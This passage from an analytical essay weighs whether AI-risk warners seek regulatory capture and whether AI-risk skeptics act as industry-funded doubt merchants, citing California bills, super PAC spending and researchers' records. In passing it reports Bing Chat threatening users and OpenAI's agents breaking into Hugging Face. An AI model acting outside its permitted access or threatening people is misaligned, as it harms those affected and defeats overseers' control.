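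One of the most useful statements came from someone who still works at Anthropic. Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, a partisan article that supports the capture charge, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, backed Coxon the next day. He put the chance that AI kills humanity within ten years above 10% and acknowledged that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence. The estimate might be hype, but the admission undercuts the claim that regulators can trust Anthropic, which a capture strategy would need them to believe.

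thezvi, a newsletter by Zvi Mowshowitz, uses such cases against the capture charge. He argues that companies running a fear campaign wouldn't discourage their own staff from talking about extinction, and he cites Robert O'Callahan, who resigned from Google's AI chip work because he thinks progress is already too fast. The argument works well against the claim that companies want as much alarm as possible. It works less well against a company that wants to control the alarm, so that the public hears "this is dangerous and we are careful" and never "we have no plan".

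### The academics

Bengio, a Montreal professor, began warning about catastrophe in 2023, two years before he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that develops safer AI. LawZero started with about $30 million from donors including Tallinn and Open Philanthropy. Bengio might have foreseen that his warnings would attract donors, but an eminent AI researcher had easier ways to raise money. Stuart Russell, of Berkeley, co-wrote a newspaper article about the dangers of superintelligence in May 2014, before there was much money on either side of the debate.

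Alexander argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. He notes that of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, Hinton and Bengio became activists, while Yann LeCun, who isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Three people are a tiny sample, and Hinton worked for Google for a decade, but the surveys that compare researchers inside and outside industry also support his claim.

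That counts against the claim that company money created the fear, but it doesn't mean university researchers will always be impartial. Hashim lists economists and philosophers who left universities for Anthropic or Google DeepMind in 2026, and notes that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median professor's salary in those fields. A professor who hopes for such a job already has a kind of tie to the companies, and nobody can tell when it began.

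Academic warnings are also harder to refute than the leaders' forecasts, because professors usually say that something could happen but not when. This protects them from embarrassing mistakes but gives listeners less to check.

### Can a sincere warning support a self-serving rule?

Alexander concludes that all the stories about corporate motives are "clearly false". He cites the agreement of outside experts and the leaders' early warnings, and argues that such a plot would be incredibly dumb. This last argument has some merit, because the warnings have worked badly as advertising. Mowshowitz cites a poll in which nearly eight in ten Americans wanted to slow or stop AI development, and Kahn reports that the investor Gavin Baker blames Amodei for turning the public against AI and fueling opposition to data centers.

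So Alexander has a strong answer to the claim that the leaders invented the danger, a fairly good one to the claim that they exaggerate it to sell software, and a much weaker one to Sacks. Sacks's charge concerns rules as well as beliefs, and a person can sincerely fear a catastrophe while proposing rules that happen to protect his company. Some accusers already grant that the fear is sincere. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Don't Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* says that most of the people it attacks honestly believe what they say about risk, but that they also want to choose who runs the technology. A blog post from 2015 can't rebut that, and Altman's may even support it.

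The American meat industry shows how an honest warning can lead to a law that favors big companies. Upton Sinclair's 1906 novel *The Jungle* disgusted readers with Chicago's packing plants, and Congress passed an inspection law within months. According to Malone News, the biggest packers had supported federal inspection since 1891, because it reopened European markets to them. In 1906 they got the Treasury to keep paying for it, while smaller rivals had to bear the costs of complying. Whether the law favored the big packers has to be judged separately from whether Sinclair was honest and whether the meat was dirty.

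To judge the charge, we therefore have to look at the rules. Accusers say that audits impose fixed costs that large companies can absorb but startups can't. According to Kahn, Amodei replied in August that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones, with exemptions for firms below certain levels of revenue or training cost. California's SB 53 applies its strictest requirements only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

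Suppose complying costs $20 million a year. A team of seven engineers would fall below the threshold and pay nothing. Anthropic, with revenue of about $65 billion a year by August, would pay 0.03% of its revenue, while a challenger that has just reached $600 million would pay 3.3%. So the threshold protects the tiny startup, the accusers' favorite example, but leaves a real burden on the companies most likely to become Anthropic's next competitors. Developers who publish their models for anyone to run, as Meta does with some of its own, could also find audits harder to pass, because they can't withdraw a model after release.

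The speed limit that Amodei proposed in November could help or hurt the leading developer, depending on its design. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new model in research on future models if it advances the frontier, and he wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. A rule that covered only the most advanced models would hold back the leader and let others catch up, while one that slowed every large developer equally would preserve the leader's advantage. Critics who say that he wants to slow his competitors are assuming the second design.

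Another useful comparison is between what Anthropic asks for and what advocates without shares in it ask for. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) describes the whole plan as a way to put Anthropic's friends in charge, yet lists a provision that would let the government block the release, and even the training, of a model. That would bind Anthropic too, and many independent advocates want it. But Townhall notes that Amodei's September essay didn't mention legal liability for harm, and none of his five principles in November is about it. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Alex Turner asked a Senate hearing for real liability, and that the senators present wanted it too. Liability grows with what a product does, so it would cost the largest companies most. Its absence from Amodei's list is better evidence for the capture charge than anything about METR's donors.

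Some risk advocates concede that their side has neglected the problem of regulatory capture. In a comment on the LessWrong post *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote that he didn't think supporters of regulation against extinction risk had thought much about how capture might make the risk worse. The problem has become more pressing. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democrats, whose leaders want an AI bill, will take control of Congress in January 2027. Leicht, in *The Flood*, expects many AI company employees to put their new wealth into AI safety campaigns and warns that money flowing too narrowly will raise suspicion. Donors whose fortunes are in AI shares will make future accusations of capture easier to document.

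### Results by group

| Test | Company leaders | Grant-funded groups | People who quit | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal documents | OpenAI's founders feared powerful AI in private and also wanted to build it first; almost nothing is public from Anthropic | Almost no files are public, so finding nothing damning means little | OpenAI's exit papers support Kokotajlo's account | No revealing files on either side |
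| Prior position | Strong for Musk and Altman, fairly good for Amodei; no defense of a particular rule | Suggests that Anthropic's money didn't create the concern; fits selection | Good for Kokotajlo; Hinton changed his mind; Coxon's record is thin | Russell warned in 2014, and Bengio two years before he founded LawZero |
| Statement against interest | Mixed: real delays, but also a dropped pledge and a pause that followed a scandal | METR refuses company money and published results that made AI look weaker | The strongest group, especially Kokotajlo; Hinton lost little | Small costs, apart from doubts about their own life's work |
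| Refuted claims | Forecasts too early, usually in a direction that flattered the product | Weak early evidence on biology; METR corrects its figures | Hinton was wrong about radiologists; Kokotajlo's group revised its dates | Few claims specific enough to fail |
| Agreement of independent experts | Supports taking the danger seriously, but not a slowdown or any company's preferred rules | The same, but shared donors make the groups' own agreement count for less | Supports concern, but not an 80% chance of extinction | They are most of the independent experts, though companies are hiring some of them |

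## The doubt-merchant charge against those who doubt AI catastrophe

People who doubt AI catastrophe also have rich backers, whom critics compare to the cigarette companies. The comparison predates most of the money. In 2018 skeptics ran no advertising campaigns and made their case mostly in academic journals, and most of them seemed to be arguing in good faith. But large companies were starting to build the technology, and nobody could settle how dangerous it would become. A company that wanted to avoid regulation could easily have found sincere doubters to quote. By 2026 the industry was spending heavily on politics, so accusers have real ties to point to.

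### How critics make the charge

Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, recalls that tobacco companies assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe, and that oil companies denied any link between fossil fuels and warming. He argues that people whose careers and stock options depend on unobstructed AI development will find it just as hard to accept that their product may be unsafe. This is a charge of bias rather than lying, since he also calls the skeptics smart and ethical. Conflict of interest is one of six explanations he offers, and another is that many skeptics haven't read the literature.

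He also reports that senior researchers contacted the people who wrote a paper on deliberately malicious AI because they feared it would affect funding for the field. Researchers can have this worry without any company paying them. AI researchers have lost grants before when grand predictions failed, as in 1973, when a critical report led Britain's Science Research Council to sharply cut its support. A researcher who remembers those years might play down talk of superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) to protect the field.

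Yampolskiy's definition of denial is a weak point. He defines it as doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk. But the consensus he describes is mainly that of the AI safety community, and he warns that most AI researchers are not experts in safety. If only people who study the danger count as experts, their agreement proves little, because many of them chose to study it out of worry.

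Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) make a more specific accusation in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They describe a "Deny and Delay Playbook", in which an industry pays for slanted research and then says the evidence is too thin to act on. To show how little the language has changed, they ask readers to guess the sources of three quotations. These come from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, a 1990 paper against climate action, and a 2024 letter by Representative Zoe Lofgren and colleagues against a California AI bill.

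The quotations do sound alike, but honest people also ask for more evidence when there isn't enough. Suppose 95% of paid doubters would ask for more, and so would 80% of honest people with thin evidence. A listener who thought it 50% likely that the speaker was paid should then raise that to only 54% on hearing the request.

### Five authors and their companies

Casper and colleagues' best evidence concerns a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, which said that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse. Five of its 17 authors had ties to for-profit companies that the article didn't disclose. One was a vice president of AI research at Meta. The others had co-founded companies such as Databricks, Together.ai and World Labs. A note added to the article in October 2024 disclosed that several authors had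 unlisted affiliations, but didn't name the authors or the companies.

The ties are real and the complaint about disclosure is fair, but it is less clear that the ties explain the article's conclusion. The other 12 authors, whom Casper and colleagues don't accuse of hiding anything, signed the same text, including Alondra Nelson, who led the White House science office under President Biden and oversaw its proposed AI bill of rights. Casper and colleagues also acknowledge that the article called for a registry, outside testing and incident reporting, though it gave regulators no particular role in them.

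The later conduct of one of the five also counts against the charge. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and co-founder of World Labs, helped lead a report on AI policy that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, requested after vetoing the 2024 bill. The report, published in June 2025, recommended more disclosure, protection for whistleblowers and outside evaluation, and it cited the cigarette companies' concealment as a warning. California's SB 53 followed a few months later, though a company might still count it as a win because it is milder than the bill Newsom vetoed.

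### Measured deaths and forecast deaths

When the Surgeon General's committee reported in 1964, researchers had already followed more than a million men and counted the lung cancers. No AI catastrophe has happened, so there are no victims to count. Skeptics reply that doubt is therefore the normal response, and that calling them doubt merchants assumes the danger is real, which is the question in dispute. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, say there is no past data for calibrating an estimate of the risk. Yampolskiy concedes part of this by reserving the word "denial" mainly for people who deny the risks of existing systems. He calls doubt about future superintelligence "skepticism" because the evidence there is weaker.

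This is a good reply, and the climate case doesn't weaken it, although the worst damage from climate change also lies in the future. Climate projections start from physics that scientists can demonstrate in a laboratory, and people have since checked some of the early ones, including Exxon's, against measured temperatures. Forecasts of AI catastrophe depend on ideas about intelligence that are much less settled.

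Casper and colleagues answer that a clean record can mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. They also argue that companies control much of the evidence. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. If regulators wait for proof, companies have a reason not to look for it. Casper and colleagues therefore want governments to start with rules that make developers document and disclose risks. A skeptic who gives catastrophe a 1% chance could support such rules, and one who opposes even these needs an argument other than the lack of evidence.

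There is also more evidence now than in 2024. Lofgren's letter said there was little scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties, which was true then and still is. But in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so an AI system acting outside its limits is no longer hypothetical, though the break-in is much weaker evidence about extinction.

The reply about measured deaths is a defense for people who say nobody knows how large the danger is, but not for those who say somebody has solved the problem or who take money to talk about something else.

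### Yann LeCun and other company skeptics

Yann LeCun is the best-known skeptic with a company job. Facebook, now Meta, hired him in December 2013 to start its AI laboratory. In October 2024 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that the idea of AI soon threatening humanity was "complete B.S." He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence, which raised about $1 billion the following March.

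His own company can't have bought that opinion, because he had already held it for about ten years. Facebook's influence is harder to rule out. In October 2013, a few weeks before Facebook announced his job, he complained online that hype had killed AI four times in five decades, but that complaint was about exaggerated promises, not danger. His best-known statements about danger come from after he was hired. In a February 2015 interview with *IEEE Spectrum*, he dismissed the idea of a technological singularity, a runaway acceleration of progress. In 2019, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Scientific American* that intelligence doesn't create a drive to dominate any more than horns do.

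It also matters when LeCun's employer gained a stake in the debate, not just when it began paying him. Facebook had little reason in 2015 to fear laws against AI catastrophe, because hardly anyone was proposing them. Its interest grew much stronger in 2023, when it began releasing its Llama models for others to run and governments began to discuss limits on powerful models. LeCun's view was on record by then. This is decent evidence that he didn't make it up to protect Llama, but weaker evidence that years at a technology company didn't shape his outlook.

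LeCun's later statements count slightly against him. In January 2015 he, Hinton and Bengio all signed an open letter calling for research on making AI safe and beneficial. Hinton and Bengio became alarmed in 2023, while LeCun became more scornful. Clarence Cook Little also hardened his position while his colleagues grew worried, but those colleagues had new counts of deaths. Hinton and Bengio had mostly seen the technology improve faster than they expected, and experts can reasonably disagree about what that implies.

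LeCun has a better record on statements that went against his interests. In February 2023, the month Meta released its first Llama model, he called large language models, the technology behind chatbots, an off-ramp on the highway to human-level AI. In May 2024, a month after Llama 3 came out, he advised students who wanted to build next-generation AI not to work on language models. He later told the *Financial Times* that people at Meta would have liked him to stop saying publicly that such models were a dead end on the way to superintelligence.

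It is hard to say how much this hurt his career. Meta kept him for 12 years, though by 2025 it had put its main AI effort under someone else. The statements do bear on the dispute, because most current fears are about the successors of today's language models. But they don't support his other claim, that engineers will be able to build safe limits into machines smarter than people. His earlier statements also deserve more credit than his recent ones, because his new company builds an alternative to language models, and the same criticism that annoyed his employer in 2024 now promotes his own product.

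LeCun's factual claims about language models have held up poorly. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves with the table when someone pushes it, because no text explains this. Within about a year, chatbots were answering that question correctly. LeCun can reply that answering a question is different from understanding the physical world, but he had said that text couldn't teach this at all. The mistake made AI look weaker than it was, which suited his research program more than it suited Meta. It is a reason to be wary of his predictions about what the next models will be unable to do.

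LeCun has also called extinction by AI less likely than extinction by an asteroid. Many independent experts think the risk is low, but the median AI researcher in the latest large survey put it at 10%, and even superforecasters put the chance of a smaller catastrophe at about 2%.

The test of prior positions mostly can't be applied to other company skeptics, because there is too little on record from before they had a commercial stake in AI. In 2015, when Andrew Ng compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, he was chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu. When Mark Zuckerberg called talk of doomsday "pretty irresponsible" in 2017, his company already had a large AI laboratory. He has since moved toward the people he was criticizing. In July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful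 about which models it released openly. This statement went slightly against the interest of a company known for open models, though it also prepared the public for a change in Meta's business.

Lawsuits have made some of Meta's internal files public, but the revealing ones aren't about AI risk. A court filing from November 2025 describes a 2020 research project, code-named Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta ended the project, and an employee compared keeping the results quiet to what tobacco companies had done. Meta says the study's method was flawed. This is a reason to be cautious when Meta vouches for the safety of its products, but it isn't evidence that Zuckerberg or LeCun privately expects an AI catastrophe. The test requires private and public statements on the same question, and no document that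 has become public shows either of them saying he expects one.

### Investors and officials

In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the investor Marc Andreessen argues that AI has no goals and can't want to kill anyone because it isn't alive. He divides people who call for regulation into "Baptists", who believe in the danger, and "bootleggers", who profit from the rules. Anyone who takes a salary or grants for spreading panic about AI, he writes, is probably a bootlegger. By the same reasoning, Andreessen is probably one too, since his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, owns shares in many AI companies, including OpenAI.

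His firm has invested in technology since 2009, before it had much reason to discuss AI catastrophe, so it has no earlier opinion to compare with its current one. Its skepticism has not hurt it in any obvious way, and its internal discussions are private. Its public claims are therefore the best thing to check.

The worst of these claims concerns the "black box" problem. Engineers can read every number inside an AI model, but they can't generally explain why it gives a particular answer. In late 2023 Andreessen Horowitz told a House of Lords committee that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". The firm's founders, along with other investors and engineers, made the same claim in a letter to President Biden. It was false at the time, and researchers who work on the problem said so. In June 2024 OpenAI wrote that it didn't understand how to make sense of the activity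 inside its own language models.

The error favored the firm, because the opacity of AI models is one of the main arguments for outside oversight. The firm could easily have avoided it by asking any of the companies it had invested in. There is no evidence that the drafters knew the sentence was false, but they were at best careless about a fact their argument depended on, in a statement meant for lawmakers. Listeners should check the firm's other technical claims before relying on them.

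Several claims made in the fight over California's SB 1047 can be checked against the bill's text. The bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety plans and made them liable for some disasters. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, wrote to Andreessen Horowitz and the startup investor Y Combinator to complain about false statements.

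| Claim by opponents | What the bill said | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| It would crush startups | It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, or more than $10 million to adapt | Mostly false as a direct effect; startups that build on other companies' models might have lost access to some |
| Developers could go to jail if others misused their software | Early versions made it perjury to lie in a safety certification; an amendment in August 2024 removed this | Misleading, then out of date |
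| A required "kill switch" would wreck open models | After amendments in June 2024, it applied only to copies under the developer's control | Wrong after June, though liability could still have discouraged open release |
| Companies would leave California | Nothing; this was a forecast | Nobody can score it, because the bill never became law |

Li repeated the kill-switch claim in *Fortune* in August 2024, two months after the amendments. By then Andreessen Horowitz was backing World Labs. Many critics of the bill had no such tie, and some of their objections were reasonable, so the false claims don't show that the bill was good.

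Casper and colleagues also quote Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, who wants new AI rules to wait until researchers understand the "marginal risk", meaning the danger AI adds to that of existing computer systems. His financial stake doesn't refute this argument. Applying the same standard showed that the 2023 study on AI and the 1918 influenza virus was weak.

Among officials, David Sacks had the most visible financial tie to AI. The *New York Times* reported in November 2025 that he held 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them connected to AI, while he was shaping White House AI policy. Sacks disputed the report, and the White House had given him ethics waivers. In August 2025 he declared that the "doomer narratives" had been wrong, because the leading models had similar abilities and no company had raced away from the others. He was right that the companies were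 close. Even Dario Amodei says the leading American ones are rarely more than a few months apart. But several companies with similar models could also cause a catastrophe, so this doesn't refute the warnings in general.

The doubt-merchant charge fits Newsom poorly. When he vetoed SB 1047, he appealed to "empirical evidence and science", which Casper and colleagues present as an example of the language they distrust. But he signed SB 53 a year later, and he could have vetoed that too if he had only wanted to please the AI companies.

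### Leading the Future and Build American AI

The largest campaign against AI restrictions is Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in August 2025. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* puts the group's funding at $125 million. According to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026), Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz and their firm gave $50 million between them, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million. The group opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development" and says it wants a national framework. Meta ran a separate operation. The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* reports that the company gave $65 million to four super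 PACs and was refunded $25 million.

Critics often slightly misstate the companies' tie to the super PAC. Bleeding the Future's campaign page, *Stop AI From Buying Our Elections*, says that "ChatGPT & Palantir" built it. But the donors the page names are Brockman, Andreessen and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, and a co-founder's donation is not the company's. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) says that the company has given nothing to any super PAC, that Brockman's support is personal, and that OpenAI does not direct the group or have visibility into its operations.

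That statement is probably accurate about the money but makes the relationship sound more distant than it was. The newsletter Obsolete, which is critical of the industry, cites reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, helped set the group up, though he says he is no longer involved in running it. It also quotes a Washington policy strategist who says congressional offices routinely describe what Leading the Future wants as what OpenAI wants. The director of Build American AI, the super PAC's sister nonprofit, called OpenAI a funder in a text message to a reporter. OpenAI denied this, and nobody has published a payment record that would settle it.

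The leaked influencer offers came from Build American AI. According to Obsolete, marketing agencies offered creators deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's AI progress as a threat to Americans. One agency made an offer to Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers paid influencers, and she published an article about the campaign in May 2026. A staff member at the agency said the aim was to shift public debate subtly.

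The offers show that people were offered money to spread a message, but not that anyone disbelieved it, because a donor can sincerely fear China and still pay people to warn about it. Like the cigarette memo that called doubt "our product", the offers record a goal. They are good evidence about the videos, though, since a creator paid to post a message is a hired speaker, and viewers who don't know about the payment can't take it into account.

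The offers also have little to do with doubt about catastrophe. They concern China, and other Build American AI advertisements promote data centers, according to TechRadar's *SuperPACs are funneling millions of dollars into pro-AI candidates*. The super PAC spent the most against Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's AI safety law and was running for Congress. One advertisement attacked his past work at Palantir, which had contracts with the federal immigration agency. Tobacco companies argued about whether smoking caused cancer, but this campaign mostly talks about other issues, so its advertisements give voters no evidence about AI catastrophe in either direction.

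Two accounts on X come closer to lying. Lorenz and Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog group, connected Build American AI to both "Doomers are dumb", which mocks risk advocates, and "John Doomer", which poses as one. Obsolete describes a "John Doomer" post that shows an assault rifle. If the connection is real, somebody connected to the campaign was publishing views they didn't hold to make risk advocates look violent. That would be a lie about who was speaking, but it would not be evidence about whether AI is dangerous. The claim comes from critics of Build American AI, and even Bleeding the Future, which is itself unfriendly to the super PAC, uses the word "allegedly". In a related case, a contractor used AI "journalists" to smear critics. Leading the Future said that it hadn't known and had ended the contract.

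Brockman is a rare funder whose private and public views we can compare. Emails from Musk's lawsuit show that in 2017 Brockman feared what one person could do with control of advanced AI. Reuters reported that in October 2026 OpenAI's executives were calling for federal safety rules while Leading the Future, a group he had funded, was spending millions to elect opponents of restrictions. These positions are compatible if he wants one national law in place of fifty state laws, which is roughly what the group says it wants. But Congress hasn't passed one, and banning state laws before it does would leave companies with almost no rules. Brockman's donation is better evidence of which rules he would accept than of how dangerous he thinks AI is.

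Brockman has since stopped giving. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) quotes a June message in which he told OpenAI staff he felt terrible about the group becoming "so much of a distraction". He didn't say the group was wrong about AI. OpenAI employees had criticized the donation, and in July some of them pledged more than $200,000 to a rival super PAC. Their pledges are more informative than his withdrawal, because they were spending their own money to support rules that could reduce the value of their own shares.

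The other side spends money too. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) compares AI money in politics to that of the oil and drug companies, but its total of more than $180 million combines donors from both camps, including Anthropic. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counts $21.3 million spent on the Bores primary by Leading the Future and Public First, the rival network that supports stricter rules. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* puts Leading the Future's share at $8 million. If both counts are right, Public First spent about $13 million, and Bores still lost. In November, most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs also lost, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. These results are very weak evidence of whether voters believe in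 AI catastrophe, since hardly any of the advertising was about it.

### Academics without a stake

Some of the most persistent skeptics are critics of the AI industry. Narayanan and Kapoor, of Princeton, wrote *AI Snake Oil*, which criticizes companies for overselling AI. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that talk of doom and talk of utopia both advertise the companies' products. If they are right, doubt about catastrophe hurts the industry, so AI companies have a motive to discourage it, unlike the tobacco companies that funded doubt about the harms of smoking.

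Their records are fairly consistent. Bender co-wrote a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, before ChatGPT set off the commercial boom. Timnit Gebru, another co-author, lost her job at Google in a dispute over the paper. She was criticizing her employer's technology, so her case doesn't show that people are penalized for doubting extinction. Authors who have built a reputation on deflating AI could also see that reputation suffer if it turns out to be as powerful as its makers say.

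The psychologist Gary Marcus shows why doubt about AI's abilities shouldn't count as service to the industry. He has criticized neural networks for decades, but he also signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause and supported SB 1047. His factual record is mixed. In March 2022 he published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, and GPT-4 appeared a year later. He was right that language models would keep making things up, but the title gave readers the wrong idea of what was coming.

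An older forecast has held up better. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, asked fellows of the main US association for AI when superintelligence would arrive. None of the 80 who replied expected it within ten years, and a quarter said never. Superintelligence had not arrived when the ten years ended in 2026. It was an easy forecast for anybody who expected slow progress, and most risk advocates in 2016 would have agreed with it.

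It is less clear that academics have no stake. Jacobin's *Big Tech Is Taking Cues From Big Tobacco's Playbook*, from May 2023, says that technology companies have infiltrated the universities that study AI, with little regard for possible catastrophe. It relies on a 2021 paper that documents ties between the companies and researchers. Casper and colleagues cite the same research to say that a large majority of computer science faculty have at some point worked for big technology companies or taken their money. Such ties are common, but this doesn't show that they produce doubt about catastrophe, and in surveys the gap between researchers inside and outside industry is small.

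Casper and colleagues also describe a bias that can arise without a funder's influence. A study of 100 influential machine learning papers from 2008 to 2019 found that the values expressed were overwhelmingly about how well systems performed, and rarely about users' rights or ethics. Researchers in a field that rewards performance will probably find the benefits of their work faster than the harms. This could make sincere academics too relaxed about AI in general, though the bias applies equally to the surveyed researchers who do worry about catastrophe.

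Many of the independent experts surveyed think catastrophe is unlikely, and many don't want development to slow. It would therefore be a mistake to infer industry ties from these opinions, as Pielke's critics did. Companies can still use the opinions. A lobbyist who quotes an honest professor benefits from her independence without paying her, and perhaps without her knowledge. The professor can limit this by saying which rules she supports, as Marcus does, so that nobody can present her doubts about extinction as opposition to all regulation.

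### Results for each group of skeptics

| Test | Employed by or founding AI firms | Investors and officials | Paid campaigns | Academics without a stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal documents | Meta's files show concealment alleged on other subjects; nothing public shows private fear of catastrophe | Almost nothing is public | Leaked offers show paid messaging, not disbelief; the fake accounts would be lying if the link is real | No revealing files |
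| Prior position | LeCun's view predates his own company and Llama, but the clear statements follow his hiring by Facebook; little for Ng or Zuckerberg | Hard to test, since the investments came first | None, since the groups are new | Good for Bender and Marcus |
| Statement against interest | Good for LeCun on language models until he left Meta; now the same claim helps his company | Little from investors; Newsom later signed a safety law | None; donors who withdrew didn't change their position on AI | Many attack the industry; Gebru lost her job, though not for doubting catastrophe |
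| Refuted claims | LeCun underestimated language models | The black-box claim was false; several claims about SB 1047 were false or misleading | Few claims about catastrophe to check | Mixed: Marcus announced a wall too early, while the 2016 forecast held |
| Agreement of independent experts | Supports doubt that catastrophe is likely, but not LeCun's near-zero estimate | Supports doubt about slowing down, but not the claim that the black-box problem is solved | Doesn't apply to advertisements about other subjects | They are part of the independent group, though many of their colleagues have had industry money |
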